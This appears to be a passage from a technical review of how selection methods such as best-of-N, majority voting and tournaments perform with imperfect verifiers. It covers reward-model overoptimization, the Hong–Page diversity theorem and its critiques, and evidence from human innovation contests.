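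Results with few attempts therefore do not predict results with many. Going from one attempt to two raises success by p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the probability that a random correct attempt outscores a random wrong one. A, a common summary of a verifier's accuracy, depends on the whole curve, but success in the limit of many attempts depends only on the curve's slope at the start. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any verifier whose success levels off below 100%, and any chosen number of attempts, there are other verifiers that perform nearly the same up to that number but whose success eventually goes to 0% or to 100%. When they tested several AI judges on one school-level mathematics question, the judges did almost equally well with up to three attempts, but their results diverged with more.

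More attempts can also lower the success rate. On problems with right and wrong answers, Dorner and colleagues prove that this happens only if the ROC curve is not concave, which means that over some range of scores, higher-scoring attempts are less likely to be correct. Suppose that 30% of attempts are correct and that the verifier ranks them above all wrong attempts, except for one attempt in 1,000 that is wrong but scores higher than any correct one. Best-of-N then succeeds only if the batch contains a correct attempt and none of these exceptions. The success rate is 96% with 10 attempts, 90% with 100, 37% with 1,000 and almost zero with 10,000. A user who checked the verifier on a few hundred attempts would probably never see an exception.

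Dorner and colleagues also compare best-of-N with generating attempts until one passes a fixed threshold. If the ROC curve is concave, the threshold rule is at least as accurate for the same average number of attempts, though the advantage disappears as that number grows. However, with the threshold rule the user cannot fix the number of attempts in advance, and running them in parallel is harder.

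### Noisy scores and the winner's curse

When quality lies on a scale, a score can be thought of as the true quality plus an error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the case where both are normal and independent, and the error averages zero:

expected quality = mean + (score − mean) × V/(V + E)

Here V is the variance of true quality and E is the variance of the error. If the two are equal, then on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean reflects quality and the other half reflects error.

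Suppose true quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, so the best of 100 scores is on average 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5, above the mean. Half of that is quality, so the chosen attempt's true quality is on average about 1.8 above the mean, compared with 2.5 for a perfect verifier. A perfect verifier would reach 1.8 with about 16 attempts, while reaching 2.5 with the noisy scores would take about 3,000.

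The winner's score also overstates its quality, here by about 1.8 standard deviations, an effect called the *winner's curse*. It arises even if every score is unbiased, because an attempt is more likely to win if its error is positive. The earlier example of 100 equally good methods is an extreme case, because the winner's whole lead (83% instead of 80%) was luck. Testing the winner again on fresh data removes the bias from the reported score but doesn't improve the choice.

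If some scores are noisier than others, the highest score may not belong to the best choice. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attempt that scores 4 with an error standard deviation of 1 has an expected quality of 2, while one that scores 3 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected quality of 2.4. A user who compares methods tested on different amounts of data should therefore adjust each score for its noise before picking.

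### When more attempts stop helping

If the verifier's errors are independent and normally distributed, more attempts always help, although the noise reduces the gain from each one. Gao and colleagues found that this doesn't hold for real reward models, which are trained to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model as the standard of true quality and trained smaller ones on its preferences. They then picked the best of n outputs by the smaller model's score and recorded the larger model's score for that output.

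As the number of outputs n grew, the true score rose and then fell, a pattern called *overoptimization*. The true score followed d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the reward model and d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n measures how far picking the best output shifts the distribution of outputs. This formula, chosen from data with n up to 1,000, also predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better true scores.

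The formula implies that the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level when d is twice as large. Because d grows so slowly with the number of outputs, the decline is gradual. If the score peaked at 100 outputs, picking would lose all its benefit only at about five million, assuming the formula still held there. Somewhat overshooting the best number of outputs therefore does little harm on average in this setting.

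*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome of extreme selection depends on how common very large scoring errors are. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that if errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the expected quality of attempts that score above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the probability of large errors instead falls faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality rises without limit.

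For example, let quality follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It exceeds 3 about once in 740 attempts and 6 about once in a billion. If the probability of an error above x is 1/x³, errors exceed 3 once in 27 attempts and 6 once in 216. Almost every score above 6 then comes from a large error on an ordinary attempt.

Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two existing reward models mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that their errors were too. They caution that real errors are probably not independent of quality. If the verifier tends to overrate bad attempts the most, for example because they exploit a flaw in the test, picking the highest-scoring attempt can do worse than picking one at random.

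Heavy tails may do less damage to best-of-N than to training a model on the same score. Best-of-N can make any output at most N times as likely as it is in a single attempt, while training can make an extreme output arbitrarily likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tails in which the probability of exceeding x falls roughly like e^(−x^θ), with smaller θ meaning heavier tails. It proves that the winning score under best-of-N grows no faster than about (ln N)^(1/θ). This limits how inflated the score can be but does not guarantee that the chosen attempt is good.

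Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume only that the scores have a known average error. Let ε² be the mean squared difference between score and true quality over the generator's attempts. They prove that, for quality on a bounded scale, the gap between best-of-N and the best output is at most roughly

C/N + ε√N

leaving out constants and logarithms. C measures how rarely the generator produces the best output, and equals 1/p if there is only one such output, with probability p. The term C/N shrinks as good attempts become more likely to appear. The term ε√N grows because picking can make badly scored outputs up to N times as common, which can raise the mean squared error among chosen attempts to Nε².

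The sum is smallest when N is around (C/ε)^(2/3), so reducing the scoring error tenfold justifies only about 4.6 times as many attempts. These are worst-case results. The same average error can be harmless if it is spread evenly, as in the normal model, or do severe damage if it is concentrated in a few outputs. Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems the damage does grow with √N, and a user usually cannot tell in advance whether a new problem is one of these.

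They also propose a more cautious rule, which sets a cutoff score, discards attempts below it, and picks among the rest with probability proportional to how far each score exceeds the cutoff. An attempt with an extreme score is more likely to be picked, but not certain to be. The guarantee for this rule does not weaken as N grows, and no method can have a substantially better one under the same assumptions. The user must still choose how cautious to be, and the best choice depends on ε and C, which are normally unknown.

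In Aouad and colleagues' model, the number of useful attempts depends on how much data the verifier learned from. The verifier learns from M comparisons, and a fraction q of all possible outputs is relevant to a given problem. The comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2qM are relevant, and the verifier has no information about any others. Picking therefore cannot do better than choosing the best of those 2qM outputs, so its gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2qM)). Once the number of attempts, N, is well above the number of relevant comparisons, extra attempts add almost nothing.

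This theory assumes that reward models cannot generalize to outputs they have not seen, though real ones can. The predicted growth with the square root of ln M still closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Because the gain depends on the logarithms of both N and M, squaring the number of useful attempts would require roughly squaring the amount of data.

### How many attempts each method needs

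Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* that voting needs on the order of 1/D² attempts and best-of-N needs on the order of 1/D, where D is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most common wrong answer. For a 95% chance of success with D = 0.05, their guarantees require about 2,400 attempts for voting and 120 for best-of-N.

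The number of attempts needed for voting scales as 1/D², in line with the earlier rule that halving a small lead roughly quadruples the number of voters needed. Best-of-N needs the right answer to appear only once. Each attempt gives the right answer with probability at least D, so the probability that all N attempts miss it is at most (1 − D)^N, which is small once N is a few times 1/D.

This comparison assumes that the right answer is the most common one and that it alone receives the highest score, which makes the verifier effectively perfect. Huang, Li and colleagues justify this by noting that the true probability of each answer would serve as such a score. But nobody knows those probabilities, and voting needs its 1/D² attempts to estimate which is largest. The result therefore measures the value of a perfect verifier and does not show that picking the best attempt with a real verifier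 beats voting.

With a perfect verifier, the number of attempts needed depends on p, which may be much larger than D. In the earlier example, where the right answer has a 40% chance and two wrong ones have 35% and 25%, six attempts give 95% coverage. With a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, accuracy nearly reaches its ceiling of 92% after about ten attempts, if the verdicts are independent. Voting needs about 600 attempts to reach 92%, but its accuracy then keeps improving towards 100%.

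Voting and picking thus have different limits, and the verifier's false acceptance rate determines which is higher. Suppose the right answer is the most common one on 70% of problems, so voting over many attempts succeeds on those. Suppose also that 60% of attempts are correct on those problems and 10% are correct on the other 30% of problems. With a true acceptance rate of 90% and independent verdicts, picking from many attempts beats voting if the false acceptance rate is below about 21%. If 1% of attempts are correct on the harder problems, the false acceptance rate must be below 7%, and if 0.1% are, below about 2%. Picking gains little over voting on very hard problems, so the verifier must make very few mistakes on the easier ones for picking to do better overall.

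Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, show that a weak judge can be enough if its mistakes are of the right kind. They run a knockout tournament in which a model compares attempts in pairs and only the winners advance. Suppose the judge prefers the correct attempt with probability c in every pair of a correct and a wrong one. If a share p of attempts is correct before a round, the share afterwards is

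p + (2c − 1) × p(1 − p)

This is always larger than p if c is above one half, so enough rounds bring success as close to 100% as desired. Starting with 5% correct attempts and a judge that is right 80% of the time, ten rounds raise the share to 96% and require 1,024 attempts. With a judge that is right 60% of the time, the same improvement requires 30 rounds and over a billion attempts, so repeating each comparison and taking the majority verdict takes far less compute.

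There is no precision ceiling here because the method assumes that the judge is better than chance on every pair of a correct and a wrong attempt. A single wrong attempt that usually beats correct ones breaks this assumption, and repeating the comparisons makes the mistake more likely. Chen, Pan and colleagues also propose a league, which ranks attempts by their average win rate against many opponents. This can work even if the judge usually gets some pairs wrong, but a wrong attempt that the judge prefers in most of its comparisons will still win.

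In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) combine voting with picking. They prove that on some problems voting fails even when each vote is weighted by its answer's exact score, because several wrong answers are much more common than the right one. Their method first discards answers that appear too rarely, then picks the highest-scoring answer that remains. It needs on the order of 1/p attempts, and further attempts do not weaken its guarantee.

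The method works because a verifier with a small average error cannot be far wrong on a common answer. If its mean squared error over all attempts is ε², its squared error on an answer with probability u is at most ε²/u. Very large scoring errors are therefore possible only on rare answers, which the frequency filter removes. The right answer has to be common enough to survive the filter, but it does not have to be the most common. Like voting, the method works only when answers repeat.

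## The Hong–Page theorem on diverse groups of problem solvers

In the theory so far, attempts stay separate until a vote or a verifier turns them into one result. Solvers can also take turns, each trying to improve on the last one's solution. Hong and Page (2004) published the best-known theorem about such groups in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They proved that, under certain conditions, a group of randomly chosen solvers does better than a group of the best individual solvers, and summarised this as "diversity trumps ability".

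### The model

A problem has a finite set of possible solutions and a value function V, which gives each solution a value between 0 and 1. Exactly one solution has the value 1. A solver is a search rule φ that starts from a solution x and stops at a solution φ(x), whose value is at least V(x). Running the same rule again from there changes nothing, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x). A solver's ability is the average of V(φ(x)) over random starting points x.

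Hong and Page impose three conditions:

- *Difficulty:* no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- *Diversity:* at every solution except the best, at least one solver can move to a different one.
- *Uniqueness:* one solver has higher ability than all the others.

A group stops only at a solution where every member is stuck. For example, the members can take turns until nobody can improve it.

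*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* gives a small example with four solutions and three solvers:

| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.5 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

If all four starting points are equally likely, solver 1 has an ability of 0.75 and the other two have 0.69 each. Two copies of solver 1 do no better than one, but solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d. For instance, solver 1 moves from a to b, solver 2 from b to c, and solver 1 from c to d. Even the two weaker solvers average 0.81 together. Solver 3 is as able as solver 2 and also differs from solver 1, but it adds nothing to solver 1 because both get stuck at b.

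### The theorem and its proof

Suppose someone draws solvers at random from the set, with repetition, and every type has some chance of being drawn. The theorem states that, with probability 1, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N larger, such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers do better together than the N₁ individually best solvers out of N randomly drawn ones.

The first half of the proof shows that a large random group finds the best solution. Let m be the probability of drawing the rarest type of solver. At any solution except the best, at least one type can move, so a random solver is stuck there with probability at most 1 − m. All n members of a group are stuck there with probability at most (1 − m)^n. If there are K solutions, the probability that the group can get stuck anywhere short of the best one is therefore at most

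(K − 1)(1 − m)^n

This bound shrinks towards zero fast enough as n grows that the bounds for all group sizes have a finite sum. So, with probability 1, a growing group eventually reaches a size beyond which it never gets stuck.

The second half shows that the group of the best solvers becomes a group of copies of one solver. If the best solver has probability q of being drawn, about qN of the N solvers in a large pool are copies of it. Once N is large and at least 2N₁/q, the pool contains at least N₁ copies, so the best N₁ are all the same solver. Together they perform like a single copy, whose average value is below 1 by the difficulty condition. Choosing N₁ large enough makes the random group's average exceed that value.

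In the four-solution example, with equal chances for each type, ten random solvers include both solver 1 and solver 2 about 97% of the time, in which case they always reach d. The best ten out of a hundred are almost certainly ten copies of solver 1, which average 0.75.

Hong and Page point out that the best solvers are identical only because the set of solutions is finite, and that in a more general version they are similar. The random group must also be large enough that its members don't all get stuck at the same points, but not so large that the group of the best solvers becomes varied too.

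### The simulation

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, which showed the effect in much smaller groups. They placed 2,000 points on a ring and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. A solver is an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12, which makes 1,320 possible solvers. For example, the solver (1, 4, 11) first looks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then looks four points ahead, then eleven, then one again, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped.

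The table gives the average value that each group reached over 50 trials.

| Group size | Largest step size | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.5 | 96.1 |

In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing group members at random lowered their individual ability very little. The result might differ if some solvers were far better than others.

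Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the experiment with groups of nine, and the random group won on 97.6% of 1,000 rings. On one ring in their data, the nine best solvers all used the steps 4 and 12, and together they used only five of the twelve step sizes. Nine random solvers use about eleven on average, so the random group can move from many points where the best solvers are all stuck.

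### The perfect verifier in the model

All solvers in the model judge solutions by the same value function and without error, so the group has a perfect verifier. The group works by search and selection, not by voting. If nine members are stuck and the tenth finds a better solution, the group moves there, whereas a majority vote would reject the move by nine to one. Errors can cancel out in the diversity prediction theorem, but here the solvers make no errors of judgment.

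However, the group does more than best-of-N, because its members build on each other's solutions. If solvers 1 and 2 in the four-solution example work separately from the same starting point and a perfect verifier picks the better result, the average is 0.81. When they take turns, it is 1. Building on earlier solutions is not always better than working independently, though. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared the two methods in simulations and experiments, and found that the better method depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem.

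### Thompson's objections and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argues that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. Her counterexample has two solutions with the same value, neither of them the best. The best solver is stuck at both, a second solver can move from the first solution to the second, and a third can move back. This satisfies the diversity condition, but no solver can improve on either solution, so all three together do no better than the best one alone. Adding the condition that no two solutions have equal value repairs the theorem. Grim and colleagues note that Page had already added a sufficient condition in a 2007 book.

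The charge of triviality is harder to answer. Thompson illustrates the proof with six solvers and a die, where each throw picks one solver. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick all six, and by assumption all six together always succeed. In 10,000 throws, the best solver will almost certainly come up at least fifty times, and by assumption fifty copies of it sometimes fail. The theorem adds little to these two assumptions. It also doesn't cover groups that lack some of the solvers, such as 20 people an employer chooses from 1,000 applicants.

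Thompson objects that an employer cannot clone applicants. This objection matters less for AI systems, since a user can run the same model many times. But repeated runs of a language model differ, and a second run may make progress where the first got stuck. Ten runs of the best model are therefore a stronger group than the theorem's ten identical copies, and the theorem does not show that a varied group would beat them.

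The theorem also doesn't explain the simulation. Solvers take steps of at most 20, so they all get stuck at the second-highest point on the ring unless the highest lies within the next 20 points. On a ring of 2,000 random values, the highest point is that close only about 1% of the time, so the diversity condition almost always fails.

Thompson's last main objection is that the simulation shows the benefit of randomness, which computer scientists have long exploited in algorithms. She built groups with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's own measure, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Grim and colleagues reply that the measure is at fault because it compares two solvers position by position, so it counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different although they use the same step sizes. Randomness helped because it produced a wide range of step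 sizes. When Grim and colleagues used a fixed rule to build groups with as many different step sizes as possible, these groups clearly beat random ones.

Grim and colleagues treat the simulation as the main support for Hong and Page's claim, and the theorem as secondary. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the claim depend on how closely a ring of random numbers resembles a real problem. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson concludes only that Hong and Page show logic doesn't guarantee that choosing the best individuals is right for every task, though a coach picking a relay team would still choose the fastest runners.

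### When groups of the best solvers win

A solver that does well on one ring of random values has no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues argue that the "best" solvers there are just lucky, since an expert should also do well on new problems of the same kind. They therefore made smoother rings by setting random values at intervals and joining them with straight lines. On these rings, good solutions tend to lie near other good ones.

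When the average interval was above about four points, groups of the best solvers beat random groups by a small margin (0.760 to 0.756 at an interval of six, on a scale from 0 to 1). At about the same interval, success on one ring began to predict success on another. On these smoother rings, almost all the best solvers included a step of 1, which lets a solver climb any slope to its top, and most included a step of 12, which can take it across a valley.

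At an interval of eight, random groups won again when step sizes could go up to 24 or more, because a group of similar solvers then missed more of the available steps. Random selection also did better when groups were larger, while choosing the best solvers did better when they were smaller. In many settings, groups that mixed random solvers with the best ones did better than either type alone.

How members worked together also mattered. In what Grim and colleagues call a tournament, all members search from the same point, and the best result becomes everyone's next starting point. This amounts to repeated best-of-N with a perfect verifier. The tournament favoured random groups more than taking turns did.

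For AI research, these results suggest that variety helps most when past performance is a poor guide to which model will make progress. If one model is reliably better on similar problems, that is a reason to give it more of the attempts, but Hong and Page's ring model can't be used to work out how many. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models aren't reliable evidence of when. *Fatal errors* changes the assumptions, for example by excluding clones, and derives an opposite theorem in which ability beats diversity.

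### The argument for diverse teams of AI agents

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) use Hong and Page's result to argue that scientific breakthroughs will come from diverse teams of AI agents, not from a single superintelligent model. They claim that diverse agents explore more possible solutions, avoid settling too early on a misleading one, and can divide the work so that some are cautious while others take risks. They add that AI agents avoid much of the conflict and delay that diversity can cause among people.

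Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make agents differ: increasing the randomness in a model's outputs, prompting copies of it to reason from different perspectives, and using models with different training data and designs. They expect the third to give the least correlated errors, because copies of one model share its blind spots even when one copy is told to criticize the others. How much variety each method produces is an empirical question.

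They write that Hong and Page prove diverse groups "can be expected to outperform expert groups" on sufficiently difficult problems. That claim is too strong, given the results on smoother rings. Singer also co-wrote the 2019 study of those rings, which includes a warning against such broad readings.

A more serious gap is that Singer and Garzino Demo say little about how a team would recognize a good solution. They write that a properly designed group would let successful ideas through and filter out less productive ones. They mention debate, voting, replication and conservative verifiers, but do not say how accurate the filter must be. They also stress that hard problems are full of solutions that look promising but lead nowhere. Agents in Hong and Page's model can reach dead ends, but they never overestimate how good a solution is.

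### When the value must be estimated

If all members of a team rely on the same imperfect verifier, and it always gives the same solution the same score, Hong and Page's theorem can still hold, but for the score instead of the true value. When it does, a large random group reliably finds the solution with the highest score, even if another solution has a higher true value.

Errors in the verifier can reverse the benefit of diversity. We can see this by adding a fifth solution, e, to the earlier example. Its true value is 0.2, but the verifier scores it above d, and solver 2 can move from d to e. From the original four starting points, two copies of solver 1 still average 0.75, because they never find e. Solvers 1 and 2 together now always end at e, so they average 0.2. The diverse pair does worse because its better search reaches the solution that the verifier overrates. Gao and colleagues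 found a similar danger in their overoptimization experiments, which used a flawed reward model to pick from many outputs.

If the members instead make separate mistakes, the group may find the best solution but fail to keep it. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of mistaking a worse solution for an improvement, independently of the others. All members of a group of ten would leave the best solution alone in 60% of rounds, compared with only 8% for a group of 50. Repeated checks before each move would reduce this problem, provided the mistakes are independent.

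Members may also disagree about what counts as an improvement. If one member prefers x to y and another prefers y to x, the group can move back and forth between them forever. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that models of collective problem-solving usually assume that scientists with the same evidence agree on the value of each approach, although in real science there is sometimes no single way to assess approaches.

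Diversity has shown no general advantage in studies of tasks where the value of the options is uncertain. In *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, simulated agents used indirect cues to judge which of two options was worth more, and whether diversity or ability mattered more depended on the conditions. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right.

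The first of Singer and Garzino Demo's three benefits, wider exploration, still holds as a claim about coverage. Models that fail on different problems are more likely to produce at least one correct attempt between them, whether or not anyone can identify it. Picking out the correct attempt still requires a good enough verifier. A proof checker with the right formal statement comes close to the theorem's error-free value function, so their case is strongest in fields that have such a checker.

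The benefit of not settling too early depends less on accurate early judgment. Singer and Garzino Demo give the example of peptic ulcers, which most researchers blamed on stomach acid after an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be correct. Variety helped here because the early estimates were wrong. But the minority prevailed only once decisive evidence appeared, so a team that keeps pursuing unpopular ideas still needs a reliable way to test them later.

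Dividing the work between cautious and risk-taking agents requires the most accurate verifier. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones, the precision ceiling is 67% for cautious agents that are right 10% of the time, but only 15% for risk-taking agents that are right 1% of the time. Using different models as judges could help if they make different mistakes, though the nine judges in Kohli's panel were equivalent to only about two independent voters.

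## Studies of human innovation contests

The solvers in Hong and Page's model are simulated and never misjudge a solution. Innovation contests provide evidence about real people. Many entrants work on one problem, usually separately, and the organiser keeps the best entry, so a contest is a form of best-of-N. Some organisers record the score of every entry, which lets researchers compare the winner with the rest and see how both change as the number of entrants grows.

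### Effort and the number of entrants

A larger contest produces more entries, but each entrant has a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to work hard. Economists had therefore often recommended restricting entry, sometimes to only two entrants. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) weighs this loss of effort against the benefit of having more entries to choose from.

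In one version of their model, all entrants are equally able, and the quality of an entry is

ability + θ ln e + luck

Here e is the entrant's effort and θ measures how much effort matters. Luck includes how well the entry suits the organiser's taste. It averages zero and follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a long upper tail, and μ measures its spread. The highest luck among n entries averages μ ln n.

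The best entry wins a prize A, and each unit of effort costs c. Entrants add effort until the increase in their chance of winning is no longer worth the cost. When all n entrants do this, each one's effort is

e = Aθ(n − 1) / (μcn²)

The table shows what this implies for contests with the same prize, compared with a contest between two people.

| Entrants | Effort per entrant | Change in quality from lower effort | Change in the best entry from more luck |
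|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 36% | −1.0θ | +1.6μ |
| 100 | 4% | −3.2θ | +3.9μ |

A hundred entrants together put in only about twice as much effort as two, but the best entry still improves if luck matters enough relative to effort. Terwiesch and Xu prove that when only the best entry counts, unrestricted entry is always the best policy for problems of this kind. The proof relies on people entering only if they expect to cover their costs. With n entrants, this requires μ to be at least θ(1 − 1/n), and whenever that holds, each additional entrant up to n raises the expected quality of the best entry.

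If the organiser cares about the average entry instead, good and bad luck cancel out and adding entrants only reduces the effort each one makes, so fewer entrants are better. Terwiesch and Xu give the example of a company whose research department would rather have one outstanding idea and 100 bad ones than 101 good ones, while its sales department would rather have 101 good salespeople than one star and 100 bad ones.

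In another version of the model, entrants can test many solutions before submitting their best. Four experiments by one entrant and six by another are then worth the same as ten by a single entrant. As the number of entrants grows, each runs fewer experiments but the total rises, though it never exceeds twice what two entrants would run.

The model assumes that the organiser can identify the best entry without error and at no cost. When quality depends on the organiser's taste, the organiser's choice is correct by definition. The model therefore describes the benefit of more entries when the verifier is perfect.

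### Evidence from programming contests

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested these ideas on data from TopCoder, which runs programming contests. Entrants had 75 minutes to write programs for three problems. An automatic test suite checked each program, and a correct program earned more points the sooner it was finished. Entrants could also gain points by finding a test that broke a rival's program. The scores were therefore objective and did not depend on anyone's opinion of which program was best.

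TopCoder divided the several hundred entrants in each event into virtual rooms of at most 20 people, who competed mainly with each other. All rooms in a division received the same problems. Room sizes varied because entrants did not divide evenly into rooms and some people who signed up did not appear. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, while adjusting for entrants' skill ratings. Their data covered 9,661 room contests on 645 problems, held between 2001 and 2007.

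Each additional rival lowered the average score in a room by 4.63 points, from a typical average of about 283. Scores fell throughout the distribution, by 1.7 points at the median and 9.4 points at the 90th percentile. The top score fell by 0.88 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that two effects nearly cancelled out for the top score: rivalry reduced everyone's effort, but an extra entrant gave the room another chance at an exceptional program. The average fell by a similar amount in contests without cash prizes, where entrants still competed for rank and reputation.

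The results differed between problems that belonged to a single field, such as geometry, and problems that combined several.

| Problems | Change in average score per extra rival | Change in top score per extra rival |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| One field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

One single-field problem was to calculate how many playing cards a person must stack to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table. The solution uses a well-known mathematical series, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A problem about basketball strategy combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, only 66 submitted a program and 47 succeeded.

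Problems in a single field usually have a standard method, so an extra entrant is likely to try what others are already trying. Scores varied more on problems that combine fields, which often lack such a method, and this gives an extra entrant a better chance of beating everyone else. Rivalry also discouraged people less on these problems, perhaps because the likely winner was less obvious.

The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but the rise of 2.2 points is less certain. The published standard errors imply a standard error of roughly 1.9 points for the rise, so the true effect could be zero. The study also doesn't show whether 500 entrants would do better than 20, because 99% of rooms had between 15 and 20 people. If scores are normally distributed and effort doesn't change, going from 15 entries to 20 raises the expected best score by only about 0.13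 standard deviations, which a small loss of effort can cancel. The study measures effort only indirectly, through scores on short puzzles with known solutions.

### Who solves posted problems

InnoCentive, which posts research problems for other companies, provides evidence from harder problems. When Terwiesch and Xu wrote, its problems reached 95,000 registered scientists, and rewards were typically $10,000 to $50,000. About 250 people took part in a typical contest, and the company with the problem decided whether any solution was useful.

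According to Boudreau and colleagues, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) found that people were more likely to solve a problem when it was further from their own field. An earlier study of 166 InnoCentive problems, which Terwiesch and Xu cite, found that success depended on attracting specialists with diverse scientific interests.

These results support the idea that variety matters when the usual methods have failed. Companies probably post problems that their own experts could not solve, so another expert from the same field may add little. But the results do not show that a random outsider is better than an expert, because the scientists chose which problems to work on. A chemist who enters a biology contest may do so because they already know a method that fits.

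### Groups that judge their own ideas

TopCoder's tests identified the best program automatically, but *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) describes an experiment in which groups had to choose the best of their own ideas. The 44 participants, university students trained in generating ideas, worked in groups of four and had 30 minutes to think of new products for students, either for sports and fitness or for dormitories and apartments.

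Each person worked under two arrangements. In one, the group worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, which Girotra and colleagues call the hybrid process, members worked alone for ten minutes, then shared and developed their ideas together for 20. At the end, each group had five minutes to choose and rank its five best ideas.

To measure quality, 41 business students rated the ideas for business value, and 88 students from the target market rated how likely they were to buy each product. Every idea received at least 20 ratings for business value and 44 for likelihood of purchase, all on a scale from 1 to 10.

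| | Alone first, then together | Together throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28.5 | 11.8 |
| Business value: average idea | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Business value: five best ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Business value: five ideas the group chose | 4.63 | 4.77 |
| Purchase intent: average idea | 4.93 | 4.58 |
| Purchase intent: five best ideas | 6.20 | 5.30 |
| Purchase intent: five ideas the group chose | 4.95 | 4.63 |

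Groups whose members first worked alone produced 2.4 times as many ideas, which Girotra and colleagues round up to about three times. Their average idea was slightly better, and their five best ideas were better by almost a point. But the groups mostly failed to identify their best ideas. The five they chose were about as good as their average idea, so choosing at random would have worked about as well. By the business-value ratings, the groups that started alone lost their advantage altogether.

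The correlation between a group's ranking of its ideas and the outside ratings was 0.16 to 0.18 for hybrid groups. For groups that worked together throughout, it was below 0.1 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Individuals' rankings of their own ideas, made before any discussion, predicted the outside ratings better than the groups' rankings did.

A correlation of 0.18 is very low for a verifier. If quality and judgments are normally distributed, a judge with that correlation choosing from 1,000 ideas does only about as well as a perfect judge choosing from two. The groups' true accuracy may have been somewhat higher, because the outside ratings were noisy. The winner's curse probably also exaggerates the quality of the five best ideas.

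The experiment also tested the common advice to build on other people's ideas. Three judges sorted the ideas by features such as the type of product and its main benefit, and Girotra and colleagues counted how many features each idea shared with the one before it. Consecutive ideas were more alike when groups worked together throughout, but the similarity did not lead to more ideas or better ones, and in one analysis it was associated with lower quality. The measure is crude because it misses an improvement to an idea from ten minutes earlier and counts two similar ideas as building even if nobody intended it.

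### Building on others' work when scores are visible

Building on earlier work had a different result in a contest with an objective score. In *“Open” Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) recruited 733 people to write a program for a problem in computational biology over two weeks, and randomly assigned them to three large groups. In one group, submissions stayed secret until the end. In another, each submission immediately became visible to the whole group, and members could reuse it. The third group had a mixture of the two rules.

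| | Secret until the end | Mixed | Visible at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Top score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Sharing reduced effort. Fewer people took part, and those who did reported working 10 hours on average instead of 14. It also reduced variety, because people converged on the same approaches. Yet the group that shared produced the best program, with less than a third as many submissions. Submitters in this group looked at about 31 earlier submissions on average, and paid the most attention to the highest-scoring ones.

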